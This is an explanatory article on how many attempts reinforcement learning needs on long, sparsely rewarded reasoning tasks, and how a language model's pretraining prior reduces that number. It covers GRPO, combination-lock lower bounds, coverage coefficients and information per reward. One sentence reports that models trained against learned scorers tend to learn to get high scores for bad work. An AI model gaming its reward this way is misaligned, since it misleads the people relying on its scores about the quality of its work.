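# Sample efficiency of reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks, and what language-model priors add

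## Attempts, rewards and prior knowledge: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Researchers have used the method on board games, video games and robots. Since about 2024, AI companies have also used it to teach language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) to solve problems in mathematics and programming. Its long-standing weakness is the number of attempts it can need. If the score comes only at the end of a long chain of correct decisions, a program with no prior knowledge can fail millions of times before it has one success to learn from. Researchers are increasingly studying how much a language model's earlier training on text reduces the number of attempts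 needed.

### A puzzle with ten steps

A puzzle with ten steps can illustrate nearly all the basic terms. Each step has four options, one of which is right. The solver picks one option at each step, without finding out along the way whether any pick was right. After the tenth pick, the solver scores 1 if all ten were right and 0 otherwise.

The *state* is the situation in which the solver has to choose, which here means the step number and the picks so far. An *action* is one pick. The *policy* is the rule that gives every available action a probability in every state. A solver that knows nothing gives each option 25%. In current systems, a neural network produces the probabilities. The *reward* is the payout. An *attempt* runs from the first decision to the final reward, and the *horizon* is the number of decisions in it, ten in this case. Other writers call an attempt an episode, a trajectory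 or a rollout. In the formal setup of *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023), the learner fixes a policy, the environment returns a reward and a new state after each action, and the episode ends after H steps. The learner aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

The *pass rate* is the share of independent attempts that succeed. The puzzle itself has no randomness, so the probability of any particular sequence of picks is the product of the ten probabilities the policy gave those picks. The know-nothing solver's pass rate is therefore about one in a million.

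A reward like this one is *sparse*, meaning it is zero except on a rare event, typically final success. It is also an *outcome reward*, because it depends only on the final result. A *process reward*, or partial credit, rewards intermediate steps. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), which analyses how models learn to find paths through a network, defines both for that task. Its outcome reward is 1 only if the entire path is valid. Its process reward gives credit when a move follows an existing link and when the path reaches the target, without checking the path as a whole.

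Rewarding each step would greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to solve the puzzle. If each right pick immediately earned a tenth of a point, a solver could choose the first option ten times in a row, then the second, then the third, and know the whole solution by the fourth attempt. But someone or something has to judge the steps. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, used a second network to score each step of a solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used no learned scorers for reasoning tasks, because the lab had seen that models tend to learn, over long training runs, how to get high scores for bad work.

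### Finding the reward, and knowing what earned it

*Exploration* is trying actions to find out what leads to reward. *Credit assignment* is working out which of many decisions caused the reward. As it stands, the puzzle is almost entirely an exploration problem. The solver has to find the right sequence once by chance, and credit assignment is then trivial because every pick must have been right.

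Suppose instead that the reward, given after the tenth pick, is the number of correct picks. Exploration becomes trivial, because blind guessing scores 2.5 on average and every attempt carries some information. Credit assignment is still a problem, because a score of 4 doesn't show which four picks were right. The solver can find out by changing one pick at a time and checking whether the total changes, which takes a couple of dozen attempts at most.

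Real reasoning tasks involve both difficulties. A correct solution to a maths problem may include a mistake that the model later corrected and half a page of working that it never used, and a single reward for the final answer credits all of it. Foster and Rakhlin make the general point that credit assignment is possible because the learner sees the intermediate states and rewards as well as the total reward.

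### What counts as a sample

*Sample efficiency* is how few samples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People count samples in at least five ways, and the resulting counts can differ by factors of thousands.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the training run for a model named R1-Zero lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million *attempts*. A program checked every answer, so there were as many *reward checks*; a checker that scored each line of working would make far more. The laboratory capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens, and at 65,536 after roughly step 8,200, so the run produced at most about 211 billion *generated tokens* (a token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models read and write). The run made only 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies about 208,000 questions and some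 26 attempts at each.

*Environment steps*, the unit that game researchers prefer, count single actions, so one attempt at the puzzle takes ten. For language models, the count depends on what is treated as an action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, explains that practitioners usually treat a whole answer as one action, which gives a horizon of one. Treating each token as an action gives the same answer a horizon in the tens of thousands. A claim that a language model copes with "long horizons" therefore means little unless the reader knows which convention the speaker is using.

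Another measure is *computing time*. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of an open family of models after pretraining, gives figures for two sizes. The model with eight billion weights had a budget of 100,000 attempts and ran for 65 hours on 8 graphics processors. The model with seventy billion had a budget of 400,000 attempts and ran for 60 hours on 48. The larger model had four times the attempts but used about five and a half times the processor hours. Using fewer attempts can also mean using more computing. For example, a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before every move in a game may need fewer moves but far more computing. Which measure matters depends on what is scarce, which is attempts for a robot that breaks things and mostly computing for maths problems with an automatic checker.

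These counts normally leave out the text used to pretrain the language model. Lambert lists open models from 2025 with pretraining runs of 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi K2) and 27 trillion (MiMo-V2-Flash). The lower figure is about seventy times the upper bound on the number of tokens R1-Zero generated during its training. Leaving the pretraining text out is fair if the question is how much one more task will require, because a single pretraining run serves thousands of tasks. But it is misleading to treat a language model's advantage over an agent that started with random weights as proof of a better learning rule, because the pretraining text may explain the advantage. The text may even have contained the solution to the task, in which case a low number of attempts measures recall.

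In ordinary reinforcement learning, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each batch of attempts, and the changes last. During *in-context learning*, the weights stay fixed, and the model improves within a task by using what it has seen so far, which is text in its input. A language model that plays the puzzle fifty times in one conversation can avoid repeating its failures because they are in its input, but it starts from scratch in the next conversation.

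### From reward to a change in the policy

Most methods that train language models by reward are versions of the *policy gradient*. In the form that Lambert gives it, with the subscripts trimmed:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the expected reward, and ∇J is the direction of change in the weights that raises J fastest. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t. Aₜ is the *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than some baseline. E is the average over attempts drawn from the current policy. The update makes the actions in each attempt more probable if the attempt beat the baseline and less probable if it fell short, in proportion to the margin.

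The average covers only attempts the policy makes, so a sequence it never tries contributes nothing. In the puzzle, the expected update towards the right option shrinks in proportion to the pass rate, and at one in a million it is almost zero. A better baseline does not solve this because, as Lambert notes, any baseline that ignores the action makes the update less noisy without changing its average.

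A language model gets its first policy from *pretraining*. The network reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The trained network is already a policy in the technical sense, with the text so far as its state and the next token as its action, but it can behave oddly. In Lambert's example, the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B was asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, then ran on into the governor of Florida, executive orders and a stray search query about plant breeders' rights.

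The *base model* is the language model before reinforcement learning begins. Many writers use the term only for raw pretrained networks, such as the one R1-Zero started from. The *Tulu 3* models instead started from a version already tuned on example answers and on preferences between answers. Whichever kind of model is used, to judge sample efficiency we need to know what it could do before reinforcement learning.

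*Tulu 3* introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training on answers that a program can check. For maths, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For instructions such as a required format, it checks whether the text complies. A correct answer earned 10 and anything else 0, so this is an outcome reward, which is sparse on hard problems. *DeepSeek-R1* uses the same kind of accuracy reward, with test cases for code, and adds an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning in the right place.

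### Learning from groups of attempts

The policy-gradient method behind R1-Zero is *GRPO*, short for group relative policy optimization. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO to save that expense by taking the baseline from the attempts themselves. The model makes a group of attempts at one question (64 in that work, 16 for R1-Zero), a checker or scoring model gives each a reward r, and the advantage of attempt i is

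Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in the attempt then gets the same advantage, which is a very crude form of credit assignment. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and usually penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, the successes get +1 and the failures −1. If only one succeeds, it gets about +3.9 and the others about −0.26, so a rare success gets a large weight. Some later variants drop the division by the standard deviation, which shrinks that +3.9 to about 0.94. Lambert considers this a drawback, since a question the model solved once in sixteen tries may be the most useful one in the batch.

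If all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same is true if all sixteen succeed, though there was less to learn in that case. *I-SDPO* (2026) computes the probability that all K attempts in a group fail as (1 − p)^K, where p is the pass rate. For K = 16, this is 18.5% at a pass rate of 10%, 2.8% at 20%, and 0.33% at 30%. At the puzzle's pass rate of one in a million, a solver with no prior knowledge would need about 65,000 groups, on average, for each one that contained a success. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems with almost no successes the "dead zone".

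*DRIFT* (2026) finds that when pass rates are between 20% and 80%, at least 83% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, a figure that corresponds to groups of eight. Developers seem to have arrived at the same range through experience. Lambert reports that many teams discard problems outside it before training starts.

The harm from the silent groups is harder to establish. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance. But a weak checkpoint fails more problems whatever made it weak, so the correlation does not show that the silent groups caused the poor performance. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) counted silent groups directly and found that 69% of 800 logged groups of four gave no signal. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level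 word problems that models of the size used mostly get right, so many of those groups probably contained only correct attempts.

The same work qualifies the rule that a model learns nothing from failure. If every correct attempt gets +1 and every wrong one gets −1, with no group average subtracted, a group of attempts that all fail still changes the model by making those attempts less likely. On average, this even makes success more likely. But the size of this effect still depends on the pass rate, and it is negligible for a model starting from scratch on the puzzle.

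### What a prior contains

The *prior* is whatever the learner brings to the task before its first attempt. Theoretical work often gives it a simple form. Foster and Rakhlin, for example, represent it as the set of environments that the learner may encounter, so a solver with no prior knowledge faces all 4^10 versions of the puzzle, and knowledge rules some of them out. A language model's prior is less simple and consists mostly of the probabilities that the base model gives to actions and answers.

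If the ten steps are a laboratory procedure, facts about the world help, such as the rule that one adds acid to water and never the reverse. Habits of reasoning also help, such as checking what step seven will need before committing to step six. Some options are implausible to anyone who has read a few sets of instructions, even without knowing chemistry, such as sealing an empty flask and putting it away halfway through. The policy represents all of this in the same way, as more probability on some options and less on others.

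*Coverage* is the probability the base model already gives to good answers. If it gives the right option 80% at each of ten steps, these probabilities multiply to about 11% for the whole sequence, and about five in six groups of sixteen attempts will contain a success. If the model is instead confidently wrong at the tenth step, with only 0.1% on the right option, the pass rate falls to about one in 7,500.

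## Theory of learning from reward alone

Theorists give three reasons why a learner with no prior knowledge needs many samples to learn a long task with a sparse reward: exploration is hard, credit assignment is hard, and a pass-or-fail score contains very little information. A calculation supports each reason, but each calculation relies on assumptions that many real tasks do not meet.

### The combination lock

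The standard example is the *combination lock*, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons. The learner starts on the right path. At each step, one action keeps it there, and any other action sends it into a dead end for the rest of the attempt. The reward is 1 if the learner is still on the path at the end and 0 otherwise. The ten-step puzzle is a combination lock.

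A solver that guesses blindly opens the ten-step lock once every 4^10 (1,048,576) attempts on average. After that many attempts, it still has a 37% chance of never having succeeded, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3.1 million attempts. Each extra step multiplies the number of attempts needed by four, so a twenty-step lock takes about 1.1 trillion on average.

Some widely used learning algorithms do no better than blind guessing on a lock. Q-learning keeps updating an estimate, for every state and action, of the reward still to come. Researchers often pair it with *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the learner takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. In a lock, the estimates start at zero and every failed attempt gives zero reward, so they stay at zero until the learner happens to pick the whole correct sequence. *Jump-Start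 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that when there are two options per step, the learner chooses between them at random because their estimates are tied, and needs at least 2^H attempts on average to see the reward once, where H is the horizon. Policy-gradient methods have a similar problem, since their updates depend on successes that the policy almost never produces.

These methods explore by adding randomness to the actions the learner would otherwise take. Such exploration is *undirected*, meaning the learner doesn't track what it has yet to try or steer toward it.

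### Directed exploration

Suppose the dead end looks different from the path, so the solver can see after every pick whether it is still on course. It can then try options at step one until one keeps it on the path, repeat that pick in every later attempt, and move on to step two. This takes at most four attempts per step, or forty in total. (Elimination lowers the limit to 31, because there are only thirty wrong options and each failed attempt rules one out.) A twenty-step lock takes at most eighty attempts, compared with about a trillion for blind guessing. The reward is as sparse as before, so the exponential number of attempts comes from exploring without using what the attempts reveal, not from sparse reward alone.

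Real environments have more states than this, and the same action can have different results on different occasions. Foster and Rakhlin analyse an algorithm for that setting called UCB-VI. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state and uses the counts to estimate where each action leads. It then adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n to each action's estimated value, where n is the action's count in that state, and plans its next attempt as if the inflated values were correct. Planning passes the bonus back to the earlier steps that lead to an action, so the algorithm can favour a rarely tried action even when it is many steps away. Each time it tries a worthless action, the count rises and the bonus shrinks, so it can repeat each mistake only a limited number of times.

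They prove that over T attempts, the algorithm's total shortfall compared with the best policy is at most about HS√(AT), leaving out constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The average shortfall drops below a chosen level ε after roughly H²S²A/ε² attempts. For the ten-step lock, which has two states (on the path and off it), this is 1,600/ε². This guarantee is far looser than 31 attempts because it also covers environments with random outcomes. But doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by only four, while it multiplies the number of attempts needed by blind guessing by about a million. The analysis assumes that the learner knows which states give reward and has to discover only how to reach them.

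Another approach in the same work is to build a *policy cover*, a collection of policies that together reach every state. It needs one policy for each combination of step, state and action, or eighty policies for the ten-step lock. Spreading attempts over every possible policy would instead require a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the horizon.

Directed exploration can require a learner to take actions that look like mistakes. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests its algorithms on a combination lock and on two environments that penalize short-sighted learners. In one of them, RiverSwim, the learner has to keep moving along a chain of eight states towards a large reward, although the immediate rewards along the way are lower. In the other, the best first action seldom leads to the later states, so the learner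 has to choose a worse first action to find out what to do in those states. Algorithms that try to earn high rewards while they learn tend to avoid this.

A task can be very long without needing more attempts to learn, provided that it keeps presenting the same few situations. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) studies environments whose rules stay the same from step to step. It proves that if the number of states, the number of actions and the required accuracy are fixed, the number of attempts does not need to grow with the horizon, contrary to a 2018 conjecture. Part of the explanation is that a longer attempt also gives the learner more steps to observe. The result does not help with a lock, where every added step brings a new right answer to find. The guarantee is also useful only for small environments, because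 the number of attempts it allows for grows exponentially with the number of states.

### When mistakes stay hidden

Any learner again needs exponentially many attempts if a wrong step looks exactly like a right one until the end. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) explain this result in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* and credit it to earlier work from 2016 and 2020. The proof uses a lock with a good and a bad state at each step. The learner begins in the good state and stays there only if it picks the right action every time. Until the last step, it observes the same thing in both states. Any algorithm then needs at least A^Ω(H) attempts to have an even chance of finding a good policy. The exponent Ω(H) grows at least in proportion to the horizon H.

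The ten-step puzzle in its original form, with no feedback between picks, is a lock of this kind. The best strategy is never to repeat a sequence, which only halves the average number of attempts, to about 524,000.

A deduction can have the same structure. A sign error in the third line of a calculation leads to a fourth line that looks as tidy as a correct one, and the only check may be the final answer. But many mathematical errors can be detected before the end, for example when a probability comes out above one or an equation fails for a simple number. Liu and colleagues' own results concern environments like this, which they call "weakly revealing", where observations carry at least some information about the hidden state. Their algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions (A) and observations, the horizon (H), and 1/α, where α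 measures how well the observations distinguish the hidden states. They also prove that less informative observations can require more attempts, because on some of these problems any algorithm needs on the order of 1/(αH) attempts, up to a limit of A^(H−1), which is roughly the number needed to try every sequence.

When the clues become clear only over m consecutive steps, some problems require on the order of A^(m−1) attempts. The exponent depends on how long a mistake can stay hidden, which may be much shorter than the whole task. Suppose a light came on after step five of the puzzle if the first five picks were all right. The solver would need at most 1,024 attempts to turn on the light and at most 1,024 more to finish, so the light, with no reward attached, would cut the maximum from about a million attempts to about two thousand.

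These results cover only the number of attempts, not computing time. Liu and colleagues' algorithm has to search through every environment that fits the data so far, and they say that it is computationally inefficient, like all earlier algorithms for large classes of such problems. Finding the best policy for an environment with hidden states is PSPACE-complete even when the environment is fully known, so computer scientists believe it has no fast general solution.

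### A lock with a hundred steps

Many environments fall between the two extremes, because their observations identify the state but the learner has to decode it. In *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019) built a test of this kind called the diabolical combination lock. It has 100 steps and ten actions per step, so choosing actions at random succeeds with probability 10^-100.

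The lock also has two good states at each step, each with its own right action, and a right action leads to one of the next two good states at random. A memorised sequence of actions cannot work reliably, because the learner has to recognise which state it is in. It sees only a list of 128 numbers, made by encoding the state and the step, adding noise and scrambling the result. As a decoy, falling off the path gives a reward of 0.1 half the time, and a learner that takes this reward can no longer get the reward of 1.

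Their algorithm, HOMER, explores outwards from the start, one step at a time. At each step, it trains a network to tell real transitions (an observation, an action and the observation that followed) from fakes, in which the final observation is replaced with an unrelated one. The network must assign each observation to one of a small number of categories, and observations that come about in the same way tend to fall into the same category. HOMER then trains a policy to reach each category, using an artificial reward for arriving there. Together these policies form a policy cover, which HOMER uses to explore the next step. It starts to learn from the lock's own rewards only after it can reach every state.

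Each algorithm had up to ten million attempts to learn a policy worth at least half as much as the best possible one. Two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, failed on every lock longer than three steps. The rarity of the prize can't fully explain this, because random picks would win it about a hundred times in ten million attempts on a five-step lock. Both algorithms had converged on the decoy. With an added bonus for visiting unfamiliar observations, both solved locks of up to 25 steps but failed at 50 and 100. HOMER solved every length tested, and its map of the hidden states in the 100-step lock had one error.

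An earlier algorithm with a mathematical guarantee failed at every length because the lock violates one of that guarantee's assumptions. HOMER's guarantee also has assumptions. No observation may be consistent with two different hidden states, and for each hidden state, some policy must reach it with reasonable probability. The number of attempts HOMER needs also grows with the number of hidden states, and this lock has only three per step. So the experiment is good evidence that directed exploration can succeed in an astronomically large search space with a simple hidden structure. It is much weaker evidence about tasks such as writing a proof, where nobody knows how to sort half-finished attempts into a short list of states.

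### Signal and noise in the policy gradient

In policy-gradient training, each attempt gives a noisy estimate of the right change to the weights. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses the *signal-to-noise ratio* of this estimate, which is the size of its average divided by its standard deviation. The analysis considers a task with n steps that each succeed independently with probability p, and a reward of 1 only if they all succeed. The ratio falls in proportion to p^(n/2) as n grows.

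A simplified calculation shows where the exponent comes from. An attempt succeeds with probability q = p^n. A failed attempt has a reward of zero and contributes nothing to the estimate. Suppose that a successful attempt contributes an amount c. The average contribution is then qc. The average of the squared contribution is qc², so when q is small the standard deviation is about c√q. Dividing one by the other gives

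signal / noise ≈ qc / (c√q) = √q = p^(n/2)

c actually varies between attempts, and the full proof accounts for this. Let xᵥ be the amount that step v adds to the gradient, and let Bᵥ be 1 if the step succeeds and 0 if it fails. Over all attempts, xᵥ averages zero, but Bᵥxᵥ averages a nonzero number μ, because successful picks push the weights in a consistent direction. Step v contributes to the estimate only if the other n − 1 steps succeed as well, so the average estimate is nμp^(n−1). The variance is of order n²p^(n−2). Dividing the average by the square root of the variance cancels the factors of n and again leaves p^(n/2).

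The table below gives the results for a few cases, leaving out constant factors in the ratio.

| Chance of success per step | Steps | Average attempts per success | Signal-to-noise ratio of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the blind solver) | 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 10 | 9.3 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 50 | 70,000 | 0.004 |
| 99% | 50 | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 23,000 | 0.007 |

Averaging over N attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so raising it to about 1 takes roughly 1/p^n attempts, which is also the average number needed for one success. With an outcome reward, the theorem therefore mostly restates the exploration problem in terms of optimisation.

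The effect of credit assignment is easier to see when success is common enough that its rarity can be ignored and a checker can judge every step. Suppose an attempt has n independent steps and its score is the number that succeeded. If training credits this total to every step, the signal-to-noise ratio falls as 1/√n, because the random results of the other steps add noise to each step's credit. If each step gets credit only for its own result, the ratio grows as √n, because the signal grows in proportion to n while the independent noise grows only as √n. The number of attempts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio, so crediting each step separately reduces it by a factor of about n², or a hundred for ten steps. Fu and colleagues leave out the baseline that GRPO subtracts, and repeating the calculation with one lowers this factor to about n. Either way, poor credit assignment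 multiplies the number of attempts by a power of n, which is mild compared with the exponential increase caused by rare success. When each step depends on the one before, crediting steps separately helps less, but the ratio stays constant as n grows. This analysis is the basis for progressive point matching, a training method that rewards a model for reaching intermediate results.

Their experiments with small language models support the general pattern. In Multi-Countdown, a model gets an outcome reward only if it solves all n separate arithmetic puzzles. The number of attempts needed to train it grew exponentially with n. They also tested models on GSM-Infinite, which generates maths word problems of adjustable length. After 400 million tokens of training with an outcome reward, the success rate rose from 13.4% to 68.4% on problems of length 8, but only from 5.6% to 8.4% at length 16 and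 from 5.6% to 9.1% at length 24.

However, the starting success rates in that test do not fit the assumption of independent steps. Under that assumption, a model that solved 13.4% of problems at length 8 would solve about 1.8% at length 16 and 0.2% at length 24, but it solved 5.6% at both. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses at the final answer, which would help explain why training gained so little even though the pass rate was not especially low. The formula also fails for real reasoning, where some steps are much harder than others and a model can notice an error and go back.

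The exponential also helps the learner once learning starts. On a fifty-step task, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% increases the pass rate from one in 70,000 to one in 194. The signal-to-noise ratio describes a single moment in training, so a very low ratio at the start does not predict the length of the whole run if the learner can find some early improvement.

### Bits per attempt

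The argument from information applies however the learner explores and assigns credit, so long as it learns only from the reward. A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward therefore carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only at a pass rate of 50%. At a pass rate of p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

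bits. This comes to 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10% and 0.08 at 1%. At 1%, the rare success is worth 6.6 bits, but the other ninety-nine attempts are failures that everyone expected, worth about 0.014 bits each.

This method gives the same answer as before for the ten-step puzzle. Identifying one sequence among 4^10 takes 20 bits of information. A blind attempt provides about 0.00002 bits on average, so the search takes about a million attempts.

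Pretraining supplies information much faster than reward alone, because the training data gives the correct next token whether or not the network predicted it. For a network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, seeing the correct token provides about 16.6 bits. Guessing a token and receiving only a right-or-wrong signal would provide about 0.0002 bits on average.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same computing time. For most of pretraining, he puts the information from each token at about 3 bits, because a model that has already learned a lot from text can predict much of what comes next. As a rough check, he notes that GPT-4 has about 10^12 weights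 and learned from about 10^13 tokens, which gives it room to store about 3 bits per token. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes 10,000 tokens or more and provides at most one bit. For the longest tasks that AI agents could then manage, Ord guesses that an attempt might take a million tokens.

The 5.3 million pass-or-fail accuracy checks in the R1-Zero run could have provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about 0.7 megabytes, roughly the size of a long novel saved as plain text.

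Ord points out that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may fall well short of them in either pretraining or reinforcement learning. A score for partial success could raise the limit above one bit. The bits also differ in value, since a lot of text on the internet is barely worth learning from. Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what reinforcement learning teaches more than the depth. Models would then become very good at the tasks they train on, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere than pretraining brought.

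These estimates are hard to reconcile with practice, because reinforcement learning often improves a language model greatly within a few hundred or a few thousand updates. The most convincing explanation is that the few bits in a pass-or-fail reward all concern success. Much of what a model learns from predicting text, such as whether an author wrote "big" or "large", has no bearing on whether it can solve a given problem. If the model can already nearly do the task, a small number of relevant bits may be enough.

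In the puzzle, a solver that already picks the right option 80% of the time at every step needs only 3.2 more bits to determine the whole sequence, compared with 20 for the blind solver. It passes about 11% of the time, so each attempt provides 0.49 bits on average. Prior knowledge reduces the amount left to learn by a factor of six and increases the information from each attempt by a factor of more than 20,000. By the same reasoning, nobody could teach a model English from scratch with pass-or-fail rewards. This is also why developers often train models on examples that resemble the target task before they start reinforcement learning.

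This explanation's account of the starting point is more convincing than its claim that reward bits are pure signal. A reward may depend only on success, but GRPO's crude credit assignment adds noise. Without a measurement of how much useful information the weights absorb in each kind of training, the claim that a reward bit is worth thousands of pretraining bits is a plausible guess.

Counting only the reward also leaves out most of what happens during an attempt. An agent that writes software sees error messages, and a player sees the board change after each move. HOMER relied on such observations. Specifying the right action for each of the 200 good states in the hundred-step lock takes about 664 bits, and HOMER learned to reach all of those states before it used the lock's rewards. The limit of one bit per attempt constrains GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward much more, because GRPO changes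 the weights only in response to the reward and cannot learn separately from what the model observed.

### What worst-case bounds leave out

A lower bound like the one for the hidden lock applies to the hardest problems in a class. For every algorithm, there is some right sequence that it will take a very long time to find, though it may find others early. Locks are also unusually hard because exactly one sequence works and a near miss earns no reward. Most maths problems have many correct solutions. If a thousand of the puzzle's million sequences opened the lock, blind guessing would need only about a thousand attempts.

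In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested how well theoretical bounds predict results in practice. They collected 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, all small enough to write out in full as tables, so they could calculate the bounds exactly. The existing bounds did not correlate well with whether standard algorithms succeeded or failed. A new measure, the *effective horizon*, was a better predictor. It is roughly the number of steps a player would have to look ahead to identify the best next action, if the player judged each position by the results of acting randomly from there.

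In a game where random play scores noticeably better from a good position than from a bad one, a player can choose good moves by looking only a step or two ahead, however long the game lasts. In the ten-step lock, by contrast, random play wins on average once in 262,144 tries after the right first pick and never after a wrong one, so a player would typically need hundreds of thousands of random continuations to tell the two picks apart.

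Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the effective horizon could predict the effect of exploring with a pretrained policy, which earlier bounds could not. The lock suggests why a better starting policy helps so much. If the continuations come from a policy that chooses the right option with 80% probability at each step, 13% of the continuations that follow the right first pick will succeed, and a few dozen attempts are enough to identify that pick.

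## Theory of starting from a pretrained language model

A pretrained model starts a task with a policy that already favours some actions. In the ten-step puzzle, a solver that picks the right option 80% of the time at each step needs about nine attempts on average, while random guessing needs about a million.

The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the horizon, but each extra step multiplies it by 1.25 instead of 4. This solver needs about 7,500 attempts for 40 steps and about a million for 62.

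A confident mistake can raise the number of attempts needed as much as a long horizon does. If the solver gives the right option a probability of only 0.1% at one of the ten steps, it again needs about 7,500 attempts, as many as if the task had thirty extra steps at 80%. A blind guess at that step would be right 250 times as often. The solver's average probability on the right option is still 72%, so the average over steps can be high even when the solver almost never completes the task.

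### The coverage coefficient

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how well a base model suits a task by its *coverage coefficient*:

C = max π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

The maximum runs over all questions x and complete answers y, π₀ is the base model, and π* is the best policy. A high coefficient means poor coverage.

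The "best" policy here is the one that maximises expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model, which measures how far its probabilities have moved. GRPO usually includes a similar penalty. With a pass-or-fail reward and a small β, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base model. C is then about one divided by the base model's pass rate, whether its successes come from one correct answer or from thousands. C is 9.3 for the 80% solver and about 7,500 for the solver with the confident mistake. If there are many questions, the one with the lowest pass rate determines C.

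A larger β limits C to at most exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward, but only by making the goal easier. At β = 0.1, the blind solver's coefficient falls from a million to about 22,000, and the best policy for that easier goal opens the lock only 2% of the time.

### How directed exploration saves reward checks

Common methods explore without direction, by sampling answers from the current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this *passive exploration* in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. They analyse online DPO (direct preference optimization), which repeatedly samples two answers from the current model, has a judge pick the better one, and trains the model to prefer it.

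The method can fail even on a single question with two possible answers, because it may never try the better answer if the base model gives it too little probability. Xie and colleagues prove that for ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds (about 134,000 at β = 0.01), there is a fixed chance that every policy the method produces scores at least 1/8 below the best achievable score. In terms of coverage, the number of reward checks must grow at least in proportion to C, up to the limit that β sets. Foster and colleagues also class PPO as passive. The same concern applies to GRPO, which also draws its attempts from the current policy.

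Xie and colleagues' alternative, XPO, adds one term to the DPO training objective. The term shifts probability from answers that the base model has already produced to untested ones. It plays the same role as the bonus that UCB-VI gives to rarely tried actions. XPO needs at most about d²/ε² checks, where ε is the acceptable shortfall and d is the number of *features*, the numbers that describe an answer to the learner. This bound does not include C. In a small experiment, XPO matched several versions of DPO while using much less preference data.

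XPO can do this because the theory assumes that a weighted sum of the features determines how one answer's reward compares with another's, so each check gives information about every answer with similar features. Without that assumption, the reduction in checks disappears. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that if the learner has only outcome rewards and the reward can take any form, every algorithm needs a number of checks proportional to the coverage coefficient. In the puzzle without feedback, for example, describing every possible right sequence exactly would take about a million features, which makes d²/ε² useless as a guarantee.

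### Why computing still depends on the prior

A learner can generate an answer without checking its reward, so reducing the number of reward checks does not by itself reduce the number of answers generated. Foster and colleagues count the two separately and use the number of generated answers as a measure of computation.

They prove that poor coverage always requires more computation for algorithms that reach answers by sampling from a model. The proof uses a base model that gives nearly all its probability to a worthless answer and a tiny probability to the only answer that earns a reward. Only one direction of change to the weights makes the rewarded answer likely, and almost every direction the learner tries has no useful effect. The learner can search through the directions, which takes computation exponential in d, or draw about C answers from the base model until the rewarded one appears.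 Its only other option is to check at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is infeasible for text.

A good prior reduces the number of reward checks needed by the passive methods that companies commonly use, but better exploration could in principle do the same without one. The prior's more fundamental role is to make the search computationally feasible, because no exploration method in this framework can avoid the computation needed without a good prior.

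XPO also has a computational problem, because its added term makes the training objective hard to optimise. Foster and colleagues show that a whole class of methods cannot avoid this problem. A method that explores only with answers drawn from the kind of policy it trains cannot both use few reward checks and run fast, even if its running time may grow with C. The proof assumes a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. It encodes such a problem in the features so that nearly every setting of the weights produces a useless blank answer, and finding a better setting requires approximately solving the logic problem.

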